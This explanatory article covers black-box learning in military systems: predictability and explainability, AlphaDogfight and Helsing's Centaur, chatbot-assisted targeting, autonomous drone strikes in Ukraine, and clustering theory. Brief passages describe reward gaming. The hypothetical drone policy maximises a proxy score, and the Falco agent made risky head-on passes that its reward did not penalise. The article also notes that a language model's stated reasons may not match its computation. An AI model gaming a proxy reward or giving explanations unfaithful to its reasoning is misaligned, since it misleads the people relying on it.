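# Black-Box Decisions in Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning, and What They Mean for Predicting and Controlling Military Systems

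## What are unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and a black box?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. It has three main kinds. Supervised learning uses data labelled with the correct answers. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many of the resulting programs are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the program gets from one to the other.

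Armed forces have practical reasons to want such programs. These include the rapid analysis of large streams of sensor data, and uncrewed vehicles that can keep working without a radio link, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). But people who use a weapon must be able to anticipate and limit its effects, which is harder when a program's outputs come without reasons. How much harder is disputed, and the answer depends on some distinctions that the term "black-box AI" tends to blur.

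### One drone, three kinds of learning

The builders of a surveillance drone that watches a road might want it to recognise vehicles, so they collect tens of thousands of aerial pictures and pay people to label each one as a car, truck or armoured carrier. In supervised learning, the program produces an answer for every picture during training, compares it with the label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. The labels also make the program easy to test, because the builders can hold back a few thousand labelled pictures, run the finished program on them and count the mistakes.

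The drone also records movement tracks, which show where each vehicle went, how fast it travelled and where it stopped. These tracks are unlabelled, and perhaps nobody could label them, since the analysts do not know who was driving. The analysts can still use clustering, an unsupervised method that sorts items into groups whose members are close by some chosen measure. The program might return five groups, one of them made up of vehicles that travel at night and stop often. An analyst has to supply a name for that group, such as "smugglers" or "bakers", and there is no answer key to check it against.

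The builders also want the drone to keep a chosen vehicle in view as it flies, but they cannot write down the right turn for every bend, hill and gust of wind. Instead, they set a reward, a number that training is meant to make as large as possible. For example, the drone might earn one point for each second the vehicle is in the picture. The program tries out turns and climbs over many simulated flights, and training makes the actions that led to more points more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

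Suppose the drone climbs steeply just before a bend. It may do so because climbing kept vehicles visible over the trees in training, or the climb may be a habit that never lowered its score. The training record contains the drone's scores but not the reasons for its actions. The score is also only a proxy for what the builders want. The drone would still earn all 600 points if it flew low enough for the driver to notice it.

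Real systems mix the three kinds of learning. The flight policy in this example would probably take its input from the vehicle recogniser, so a recognition error could cause a strange manoeuvre.

### Why nobody can read a neural network like a rulebook

The recogniser would very likely be a neural network, and so would the flight policy. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ puts out

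f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The first layer takes in the brightness of the pixels, and the last puts out a score for each type of vehicle. Training consists of nudging the weights and constants, over and over, in whichever direction reduces the error or raises the reward.

No single step here is mysterious. The difficulty lies in how many steps there are and how they share the work. A grey picture 100 pixels on a side holds 10,000 numbers, so a first layer of 1,000 units, each connected to every pixel, needs ten million weights before the second layer begins. (Designers of image networks cut the count by reusing weights across the picture, but millions usually remain.)

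A rulebook might contain the line "If the vehicle is longer than six metres and runs on tracks, report an armoured vehicle." A reviewer can read that rule, ask what happens when a bulldozer drives past, and delete it. The network has no such line. Whatever it computes about tracks is typically spread over a great many weights that also help distinguish other things, so a reviewer who changed one weight would usually see no effect or several small ones. Engineers can print every weight, but interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes inside, so far offers only partial methods for getting from those numbers to a reason.

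Learning from data does not always produce a black box. If the analysts cluster their tracks by speed and number of stops alone, they can plot the groups on a sheet of paper and see where the borders run, which they cannot do with three hundred measurements per track. So a model's form and size affect how readable it is at least as much as the kind of learning that produced it.

People can also fail to understand a program for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of the model. A commander who has just received the drone could face all three. The manufacturer may refuse to hand over the code, or the commander's staff may be unable to read it. Even the manufacturer's engineers, with full access and the necessary training, may be unable to say why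 the drone climbed before the bend.

Disclosure can in principle end secrecy, and hiring experts or training staff can fix a lack of expertise, but neither does much about opacity that comes from the model itself. Secrecy is still an issue between states. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE) in September 2026 that nobody should read the group's report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

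### Predicting a system and explaining it

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Through a Glass, Darkly* points out that writers on military AI use "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and they do not all mean the same things by it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, is a useful starting point. It is built around the demands that an AI system do what people expect of it and that it do so for intelligible reasons, and a system can meet one demand but fail the other.

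Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do and what effects it will have. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines predictability in the narrow sense as knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense as knowledge of the outcome. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task as intended under stated conditions. Explainability is how far people can give users understandable reasons for a system's outputs.

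Finally, traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, design and steps that led to an output. It requires less than explanation does. A good log can show which version of the drone's software was running, which picture it received and what score it gave to "truck", without showing why the score was high. Such records are still useful, and Persi Paoli and colleagues link traceability, or at least sound documentation, to states' duty to investigate alleged violations of the law of war.

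The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to show that a weapon can be reliable and easy to understand but still unpredictable in its effects. A mine may be highly reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and anyone can understand the mechanism. But the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The same is true of a loitering weapon that circles until it detects a certain type of radar signal, then dives on the source. Its user knows exactly what triggers it, but not which radar it will strike or whether civilians are nearby.

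The opposite case is a system that people can predict but not explain. The drone's recogniser is an example, as long as it works in conditions like those it was tested in. A system may be predictable or not, and explainable or not, which gives four possible cases.

| | People can predict its effects fairly well | People cannot predict its effects well |
|---|---|---|
| **People can explain how it works** | A ship's close-in defence gun that selects incoming objects by speed and heading, used on the open sea | An anti-personnel landmine |
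| **People cannot explain how it works** | A neural network that recognises vehicles, used in the desert where its makers tested it | The same network, moved to snow without new tests |

Two cautions apply to the table. First, predictability is a matter of degree, and the ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some extent because its surroundings trigger it. Second, the prediction in the lower left cell is statistical. If the recogniser got 94 of every 100 test pictures right, its makers can expect about six errors in the next hundred similar pictures, but they cannot predict which pictures it will get wrong.

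The bottom row shows the same network in different weather. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the move from desert to snow to warn that performance in one environment does not carry over to another. Such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift. Predictability therefore depends on both the system and its setting, so a specification sheet alone cannot guarantee it.

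Nobody can explain the recogniser, but Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations matter rather little to users who can predict what a system will do. Soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it will not, and training can teach them this without making them engineers. Wood compares them to the handlers of animals in combat roles, who learn what an animal will do and work closely with it without fully knowing why it does it. Explanations may even do harm, by giving users the impression that an explainable system is unlikely to go wrong.

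This is persuasive for conditions the handler has experienced, but less so in the first week of snow. If an engineer discovers that the recogniser relies heavily on the dust plumes behind moving vehicles, the engineer can expect trouble on a snow-covered road before anyone has flown over one. A record of past successes in the desert would not have revealed this. Wood accepts that explanations have this use, but for the people who design and troubleshoot systems, not for those who deploy them. Since the people who deploy a system depend on that earlier work, part of the disagreement is about who needs the explanation and when.

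### Policies that stop learning and policies that do not

Experience with a system is also a less reliable guide to its behavior if the system changes. Builders can prevent such changes by freezing a policy before use, which means ending training so that the deployed system has the same weights as the one testers examined. A frozen policy produces the same outputs from the same inputs, unless its designers built in an element of chance. Freezing does not prevent distribution shift, because the system will still encounter inputs in the field that no tester tried.

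Alternatively, builders can let the policy keep learning in use. A drone that kept losing vehicles among tall buildings might be much better at following them by the third day. But the test results would then apply to an earlier version of the policy, and two identical drones may behave differently after a week over different towns. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that operators of systems that keep learning need additional training, so that their understanding of the system and their trust in it keep matching how it behaves. Persi Paoli and colleagues call for continuous evaluation and repeated legal review of systems whose performance changes with new data.

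A middle course is for the builders to gather data from the field, retrain the policy at home, test it and send out a new frozen version. This allows checks at each update.

The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), includes a measure under which states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This measure covers changes to mission parameters, not learning as such, so a drone that learned to use its camera better in flight would seem to comply if its area and permitted targets stayed fixed.

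### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what control over it means

So far the drone only watches. If its builders add a missile, but an operator decides whether to fire at a vehicle the network flags, the drone is still not an autonomous weapon. Puscas makes this point about systems that use deep learning to find targets and leave the engagement to a person. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. This is in substance the working characterisation that the GGE on LAWS had in December 2025. A weapon can still fit it if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand.

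The Group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record the Group's understanding that the paragraph depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers built it for. In the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair also distinguished a particular formation chosen by the attackers from a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to engage. A weapon that chooses objects within a class in this way still falls under the characterisation. The text remains a working one because the Review Conference closed in November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

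The characterisation does not depend on machine learning. Existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rule-based software, according to the ICRC, which cites a 2017 count of 49 such systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing treaties for not distinguishing these conventional systems from AI-powered ones. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without being a black box. Black boxes can also include software that is not a weapon, such as a clustering program in an intelligence office.

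"Control" is among the most contested words in the Group's debates, but Puscas finds that it takes three forms in practice: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and human supervision while it operates. The GGE on LAWS draft more specifically lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements, and either the ability to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism for it to disable itself.

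Most of these limits work without anyone understanding the policy. Suppose the armed drone may operate for thirty minutes, inside a square five kilometres on a side, with two missiles. If something independent of the network enforces these limits, the drone can make at most two attacks, all within the square and the half hour, whatever the network computes. Enforcing them takes only a clock, a position fix and a count of missiles. But if the drone may attack only armoured vehicles, and the network identifies them, that limit is only as reliable as the network. Commanders can compensate by choosing an area with little or no civilian traffic, where a misidentified object is less likely to be a civilian vehicle.

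According to the ICRC, an operator can stop a system only if they know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a working link or physical control through which to do it. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could deactivate the systems. Stopping can also be dangerous, since an aircraft, for example, cannot halt in mid-air. The operator also needs some knowledge of what the system will do next in order to judge when to step in. As one safeguard, the ICRC suggests designing the weapon so that it always alerts the operator, and leaves enough time for a person to intervene, before it begins an attack.

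## Where do armed forces use these methods?

Armed forces use unsupervised learning mostly to help people make sense of data, such as which radar sent a pulse or which ship has left its usual route. They have used reinforcement learning (RL) mostly to fly aircraft, first in simulators and more recently in supervised test flights. There is little public evidence that any armed force has fielded a weapon steered by an RL policy. But public records are incomplete, because militaries seldom publish which algorithms their equipment runs and manufacturers often call a product "AI" without naming the method.

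### Sorting signals and movements without labels

A warship in a busy strait may receive many thousands of radar pulses a second, all mixed together. Its electronic-warfare receiver has to group the pulses by the radar that sent them, a task called deinterleaving. The receiver measures each pulse's frequency, length, direction and time of arrival.

Suppose a receiver picks up one stream of pulses at about 9.4 gigahertz from the north-east and another at about 3 gigahertz from the south. On a plot of frequency against direction, the pulses form two clumps, and a clustering program can separate them without a list of the radars in the area. The receiver then measures the interval between pulses in each group, such as 1,000 microseconds in the first, and can compare it, along with the frequency and pulse length, against a library of known radars.

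People built that library from identified recordings, so labels do enter the process at the end. Clustering works before anyone has identified the radar, so it can pick out one that is missing from the library. But it may split a radar that hops between frequencies into several groups, or merge two identical radars on the same bearing into one.

Receivers have sorted pulses automatically for decades, often by fixed rules. It is hard to find out how many receivers now in service use learned clustering, because navies have good reason to hide their receivers' methods from enemies.

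Similar methods can pick out unusual ship movements. Larger ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position and speed. From months of these broadcasts, a program can learn the usual traffic on a route and score each new ship by how badly it fits. The simplest score is

z = |x − m| / s

where x is the ship's speed, m is the average speed on that stretch of water and s is the typical spread around the average. If ships usually pass at 12 knots with a spread of 2, a ship moving at 3 knots scores 4.5 and the program flags it. Practical systems also consider headings, stops and gaps in the broadcasts. TREAD, a research program that NATO's maritime research centre in Italy developed in the early 2010s, works out the routes themselves by clustering the points where ships enter an area, stop and leave. A high score means only that a ship is unusual. Its crew may be interfering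 with an undersea cable, or waiting for a mechanic.

Pattern-of-life analysis applies the same idea to people, buildings and vehicles on land. Analysts collect repeated observations and look for a routine, such as where someone sleeps or which trucks visit a warehouse on Fridays. Departures from the routine become leads. Mistakes can do more harm here, because some leads are used to choose targets. The best-known programs that scored people using such data, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET and Israel's Lavender, reportedly also learned from people analysts had already labelled, so neither is purely unsupervised.

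### The AlphaDogfight trials

Military use of RL is easier to follow, partly because the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest in public. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

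Dogfighting suits RL well. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the simulation ran much faster than real time, so a program could fight a great many practice battles, and that the fixed rules of the game were easy to turn into a reward. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where they worked, built the arena and supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level. The most advanced was an RL agent that had learned through self-play, training against earlier, frozen versions of itself. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the laboratory's software added a copy to the pool of opponents. The agent therefore always had opponents near its own level, and no human had to demonstrate how to fly.

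Some contestants did not use RL. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes entries ranging from rule-based systems to programs that learned the whole task. Pope, Ide and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's entry, which had three separately trained policies, each suited to certain situations in a fight, and a fourth policy that chose which of them to use at any moment.

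Pope and colleagues also set out the rules of the game. Programs could adjust the throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft instead did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

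which comes to 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its "health" ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

The cone was only about 105 feet across at its far end, so small differences in aim mattered a lot. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the contest with an RL agent called Falco, which had trained on at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. In August 2020, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's elite weapons instructor course, 5–0. The pilot never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020).

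Falco won largely through head-on gun attacks. In its earlier fights against other programs, it would turn straight towards its opponent, fire and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid human pilots to face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. The Center for Public Integrity explains that these rules prevent accidents, but that keeping some distance also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

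The arena's reward counted only damage to the opponent and gave no credit for keeping a safe distance. Head-on passes also favoured precise aim, the program's main strength. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, using aggressive manoeuvres to survive the first few passes, but still lost.

The 5–0 score is good evidence that RL can beat an expert at a well-defined game, but much weaker evidence about real air combat, where information is incomplete and a collision can be fatal. The programs received their opponent's exact position, speed and heading at every step, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues name this "perfect state information" as an unrealistic feature of the trials. In a real aircraft, the pilot or program has to work out where the opponent is from sensors that can be wrong or lose track of it. Justin Mock, who commentated on the event for DARPA, called the result "a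 giant leap" but limited the claim to "this specific scenario", as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

### From the simulator to the cockpit

DARPA's follow-on programme flew AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16, against F-16s with human pilots. The clearest European example of RL in flight is Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German defence company Helsing. Helsing (2025) reports that it trained Centaur through self-play RL and that the agent controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025.

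These flights tested Centaur in beyond-visual-range combat rather than dogfights. In such combat, aircraft manoeuvre to fire missiles at opponents their pilots cannot see. Centaur controlled the aircraft's movements and told the pilot when to fire, while a safety pilot could take back control at any time. It relied on the Gripen's own sensors, so one of the main objections to AlphaDogfight does not apply.

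Saab tested an AI agent on Gripen jets in three flights, the last against a real Gripen D, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. The test team changed the starting distances and speeds, and sometimes cut off command-and-control data, to see how well the agent adapted. Antoine Bordes of Helsing estimated that a few hours of simulation had given the agent the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience.

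Helsing called Centaur's abilities "human-level", but its announcement included no score for the engagements. The three flights show that a policy trained in simulation can fly a modern fighter through combat manoeuvres under supervision, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would make a serious mistake.

In September 2026, Helsing reported that Centaur had repeatedly outwitted human pilots in simulated fights, this time flying the company's planned uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa. The jet will not make its first flight until 2027, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

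In July, an AI agent flew a converted F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). A test pilot took off, handed control to the software and took back control to land, according to Aerospace America. The programme is called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but the name is not evidence that the agent learned by RL. In November, Saab unveiled a family of AI agents that it had already flown on the Gripen E. They use "various AI techniques", according to *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), so it is unclear how much they rely on RL.

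Pope and colleagues also cite a study in which RL agents learned to fly simulated aircraft cooperatively in a US Air Force combat simulator. This is harder than a duel because each aircraft's best move depends on what its partners are learning to do. Real drones can fly as a swarm without RL if programmers write the rules for spacing and sharing out targets by hand. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "swarm" in a news report about whether or how the drones learned.

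### Language models in target selection

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, combine both kinds of learning. In the first stage, a model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text to predict what comes next. Given "The convoy crossed the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the actual word was "river" and the model gave it a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p. The penalty is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.69 for 0.5, so training to reduce it pushes the model to give the actual word a higher probability. Specialists often call this self-supervised learning, because the answers come from the text itself, but it needs no human labels.

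In later stages, developers usually show the model examples of good answers and then use RL. People or other programs rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The resulting neural network has billions of weights, which makes it a much larger black box than a vehicle recogniser. It can produce a fluent reason for its answer, but that reason is another output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

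The US military used a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Washington Post, as summarised in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The figure doesn't show what the chatbot contributed. It might, for example, have found missile launchers in satellite pictures, summarised intelligence reports on launchers that analysts had already found, or ranked a list of launchers by importance. An error would mean something different in each case. The figure also doesn't show how many of the targets were correct or how long anyone spent checking them.

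Under current US concepts of operation, AI may help to detect, identify or prioritise targets while a person decides whether to attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A chatbot used this way is not an autonomous weapon, but its mistakes can still lead to a strike on the wrong building if the person approving the strike misses them.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, though he did not rule out such weapons in future. The Department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, with limits set by the law and its own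 policies rather than by a supplier's terms. Its officials said they did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement.

The Department argued that it should be the one to judge whether the models were reliable enough, which did not require it to claim that they were. This position has some merit, because the military can test a complete weapon in realistic conditions, which a software supplier usually cannot do. But the supplier may know more about how the model fails, and testers learn more when they know which failures to look for.

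### Autonomous drone killings in Ukraine

Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 described drones that killed people after choosing their targets without a human operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), both sides had until then used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target an operator had already picked.

The earlier event reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, but came to light in June 2026. Ukrainian forces are said to have switched ten drones into a "Terminator mode", in which the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. At least two soldiers died, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

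The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal notes. A developer may know exactly what happened but also has a commercial interest in the story. These accounts do not identify the learning method.

There is more physical evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Human operators had programmed it to fly to the station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officials and drone experts interviewed for the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

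Investigators had several reasons to think no pilot was flying the drone that killed the three people. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that can run image-recognition networks. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones, but it was Ukrainian experts and officials who concluded that the computer made the targeting decisions.

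Because the module was unencrypted, the investigators could view the terrain pictures the drone used for navigation and the code that listed its target types. Katola (2026) calls the code "readable" in the headline of *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. The recogniser is still opaque, because the list of targets cannot show why the network would take a particular white cylinder for a propane tank.

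The available descriptions suggest that the drone's developers used supervised learning. Kramer reports that they had trained it to recognise propane tanks, which developers normally do with labelled pictures. Vadym Kushnikov, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". This could mean that the developers used computer-generated pictures, which come with labels because the program that draws a tank also records where it is. It could conceivably mean that they used RL in a simulator, but no published finding establishes that, and nothing suggests that they used clustering.

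The recogniser may not have made a mistake. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the immediate cause may have been poor navigation. People had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks in these trials. If they were right, the drone would have hit one of these objects had the recogniser worked perfectly.

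Castellanos-Jankiewicz discusses both Ukrainian cases in an argument about black-box weapons that adapt in real time and find opportunities their designers did not foresee. Some learning systems do this, but no public evidence shows that these drones did. His narrower point that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim" is better supported. It would apply equally to a drone that found propane tanks with a few hand-written rules about shape and colour.

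## Why is it hard to say what a cluster means, and can it be explained?

A clustering program will sort almost any data into groups, whether or not the groups correspond to anything in the world. The result depends on what people chose to measure, which units they used and how the program measures similarity. An analyst then has to decide what each group means. Researchers have good methods for showing why an item was placed in one group rather than another. These methods can expose a bad grouping, but they cannot show whether a group of phones belongs to couriers or journalists.

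### Two groupings of the same four tracks

The best-known clustering method is k-means. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the program looks for the groups and centres that make this cost as small as possible:

cost = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the centre of group j, and the inner sum runs over the items x in that group. In other words, the program squares each item's distance from the centre of its group and adds up the results. It starts with k guessed centres and then alternates between two steps:

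1. Assign every item to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the items assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the cost, and there are only so many ways to divide up the items, so the program eventually stops.

Suppose a surveillance drone has recorded four vehicle tracks. Vehicle A drove 20 km and stopped once, B drove 22 km and stopped 9 times, C drove 60 km and stopped once, and D drove 62 km and stopped 9 times. An analyst asks for two groups, and the program happens to start with A and B as the centres. C and D are slightly nearer to B, so the program puts A on its own and B, C and D together. The second centre then moves to the average of those three, at 48 km and about 6.3 stops. B is now much nearer to A, so the program moves it into A's group. The final groups are A with B and C with D, which separates short trips from long ones.

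If the analyst enters the same distances in hundreds of kilometres, the 40 km difference between A and C shrinks to 0.4, but the difference of eight stops between A and B still counts as 8. The tightest grouping is now AC and BD, which separates vehicles that stopped once from vehicles that stopped often.

| Grouping | Cost in kilometres | Cost in hundreds of kilometres | Cost after standardising |
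|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 68 | 64 | 4.01 |
| AC and BD | 1,600 | 0.16 | 3.99 |

The vehicles did the same things in both cases, and nobody could tell from these eight numbers which grouping is right. An analyst estimating fuel use might want the first grouping, and one looking for delivery rounds might want the second.

The last column shows a common remedy, standardising, which divides each measurement by its typical spread so that distance and stops count equally. Here it narrowly favours grouping A with C and B with D. If D had stopped eight times instead of nine, it would have favoured grouping A with B and C with D. Giving both measurements equal weight is also a choice that someone has to be able to defend.

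The starting centres can matter too. With hundreds of kilometres as the unit, a program that starts with A and C as its centres gets stuck on the groups AB and CD, which have 400 times the error of the best grouping. Engineers therefore run the program from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. They cannot choose the units this way, because errors in different units are not comparable.

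Other clustering methods define closeness differently. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), which used 42 real data sets, treats each method as having its own implicit definition of a cluster. Users therefore have to decide which definition suits their purpose.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes between constructive and realist aims in clustering. An army that divides a city into five patrol sectors has a constructive aim, since it needs convenient groups whether or not the city has five natural parts. An analyst who wants to know which trucks belong to the same smuggling network has a realist aim. Hennig argues that even then, the real structure cannot be found from the data alone. The same trucks also form real groups by owner, cargo and home town, so the analyst has to know how membership of a network would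 show up in the measurements.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better method might seem to remove the need for such choices. But Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once. The theorem covers methods that take the distances between items and return a single set of non-overlapping groups. The conditions are:

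- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible way of grouping the items, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Four items, A, B, C and D, are enough to show the clash. Richness means that some set of distances makes the method put all four in one group. If we shrink these distances, making A–B and C–D far smaller than the rest, consistency requires the method to keep the single group, because only distances within the group shrank. We can then multiply all the distances by a number large enough that A and B end up far from C and D, while A stays close to B and C stays close to D. Scale invariance still requires a single group.

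But richness also implies that some other set of distances produces the groups AB and CD. With enough shrinking and stretching, the new distances within each pair are smaller than in that set, and the new distances between the pairs are larger. Consistency therefore requires the method to return AB and CD, and it cannot return both answers.

Every method has to give something up. For example, k-means fails richness because the user fixes the number of groups in advance.

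Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, attribute the impossibility largely to how Kleinberg set up the problem. They disagree with people who take the theorem to mean that nobody can define clustering. They focus on his consistency condition. Suppose the items form six good groups, arranged in three pairs, and the pairs then move much further apart while all other distances stay the same. The six groups may be as good as ever, but three larger groups may now be better. The consistency condition forbids a method from switching from six groups to three.

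Ackerman and Ben-David instead apply the conditions to a score for the quality of a grouping. Their version of consistency requires that tightening and separating the groups never worsens the grouping's score, but a rival grouping's score may improve even more. With this change, all three conditions are compatible. One score that meets them divides each item's distance from the nearest centre by its distance from the second-nearest and averages the results, so a lower score is better.

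This reply defends clustering theory convincingly, but it does not help the analyst with the four tracks. With items serving as centres, as Ackerman and Ben-David propose, AB and CD score about 0.20 in kilometres, and AC and BD score about 0.05 in hundreds of kilometres. Both scores are good, but they measure how tight the groups are in the chosen units, not whether those units were right. Scale invariance does not help either, because it applies when every distance is multiplied by the same number, and the analyst rescaled only one of the two measurements.

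More recently, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) showed that close counterparts of the three conditions are compatible if a method can return nested groups, such as AB and CD inside ABCD. The method can then keep the large group and also show the pairs that have formed within it. Infinitely many methods satisfy these counterparts. They all find groups that are sufficiently well separated, but they can disagree about the rest. So an analyst has more reason to trust groups with wide gaps between them, provided that the distances are meaningful.

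### When a neural network supplies the measurements

Distance and number of stops have names, but many systems cluster features learned by a neural network, which might turn each aerial picture into a list of 512 numbers. Training arranges these numbers so that pictures it treats as similar get similar lists, and the clustering program then measures distances between the lists. The centre of a group is a list of 512 averages, none of which has a name. Analysts can look through the pictures in a group and guess what they have in common, but they may guess wrong.

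Someone still has to choose what counts as close, but here they do it indirectly, through the training task. CLIP, a widely used image model, learned by matching pictures with their captions. Writing and faces help with that task, so CLIP's features emphasise them. SimCLR, another model, learned to recognise two crops of the same picture as a pair. A person in the middle of the picture is often enough to identify the pair, so the model's features respond strongly to people, even in pictures of fish.

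These examples come from Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues in its handler's posture and expression. Researchers use the horse's name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

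Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays, all without Covid-19, with 535 from a newer and more varied collection that included Covid patients. They trained a simple classifier to detect Covid from PubMedCLIP's features. It reached 88.6% accuracy, weighting both classes equally. But accuracy was only 75.2% on the newer collection, where the classifier wrongly reported Covid in 40% of the X-rays without it.

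To find out why, the researchers traced the similarity between pairs of Covid X-rays back to regions of the pictures. Much of it came from written annotations that appeared on both X-rays. The exact rate is uncertain because the 40% figure rests on only 25 test pictures, but the tracing gives independent evidence of the problem.

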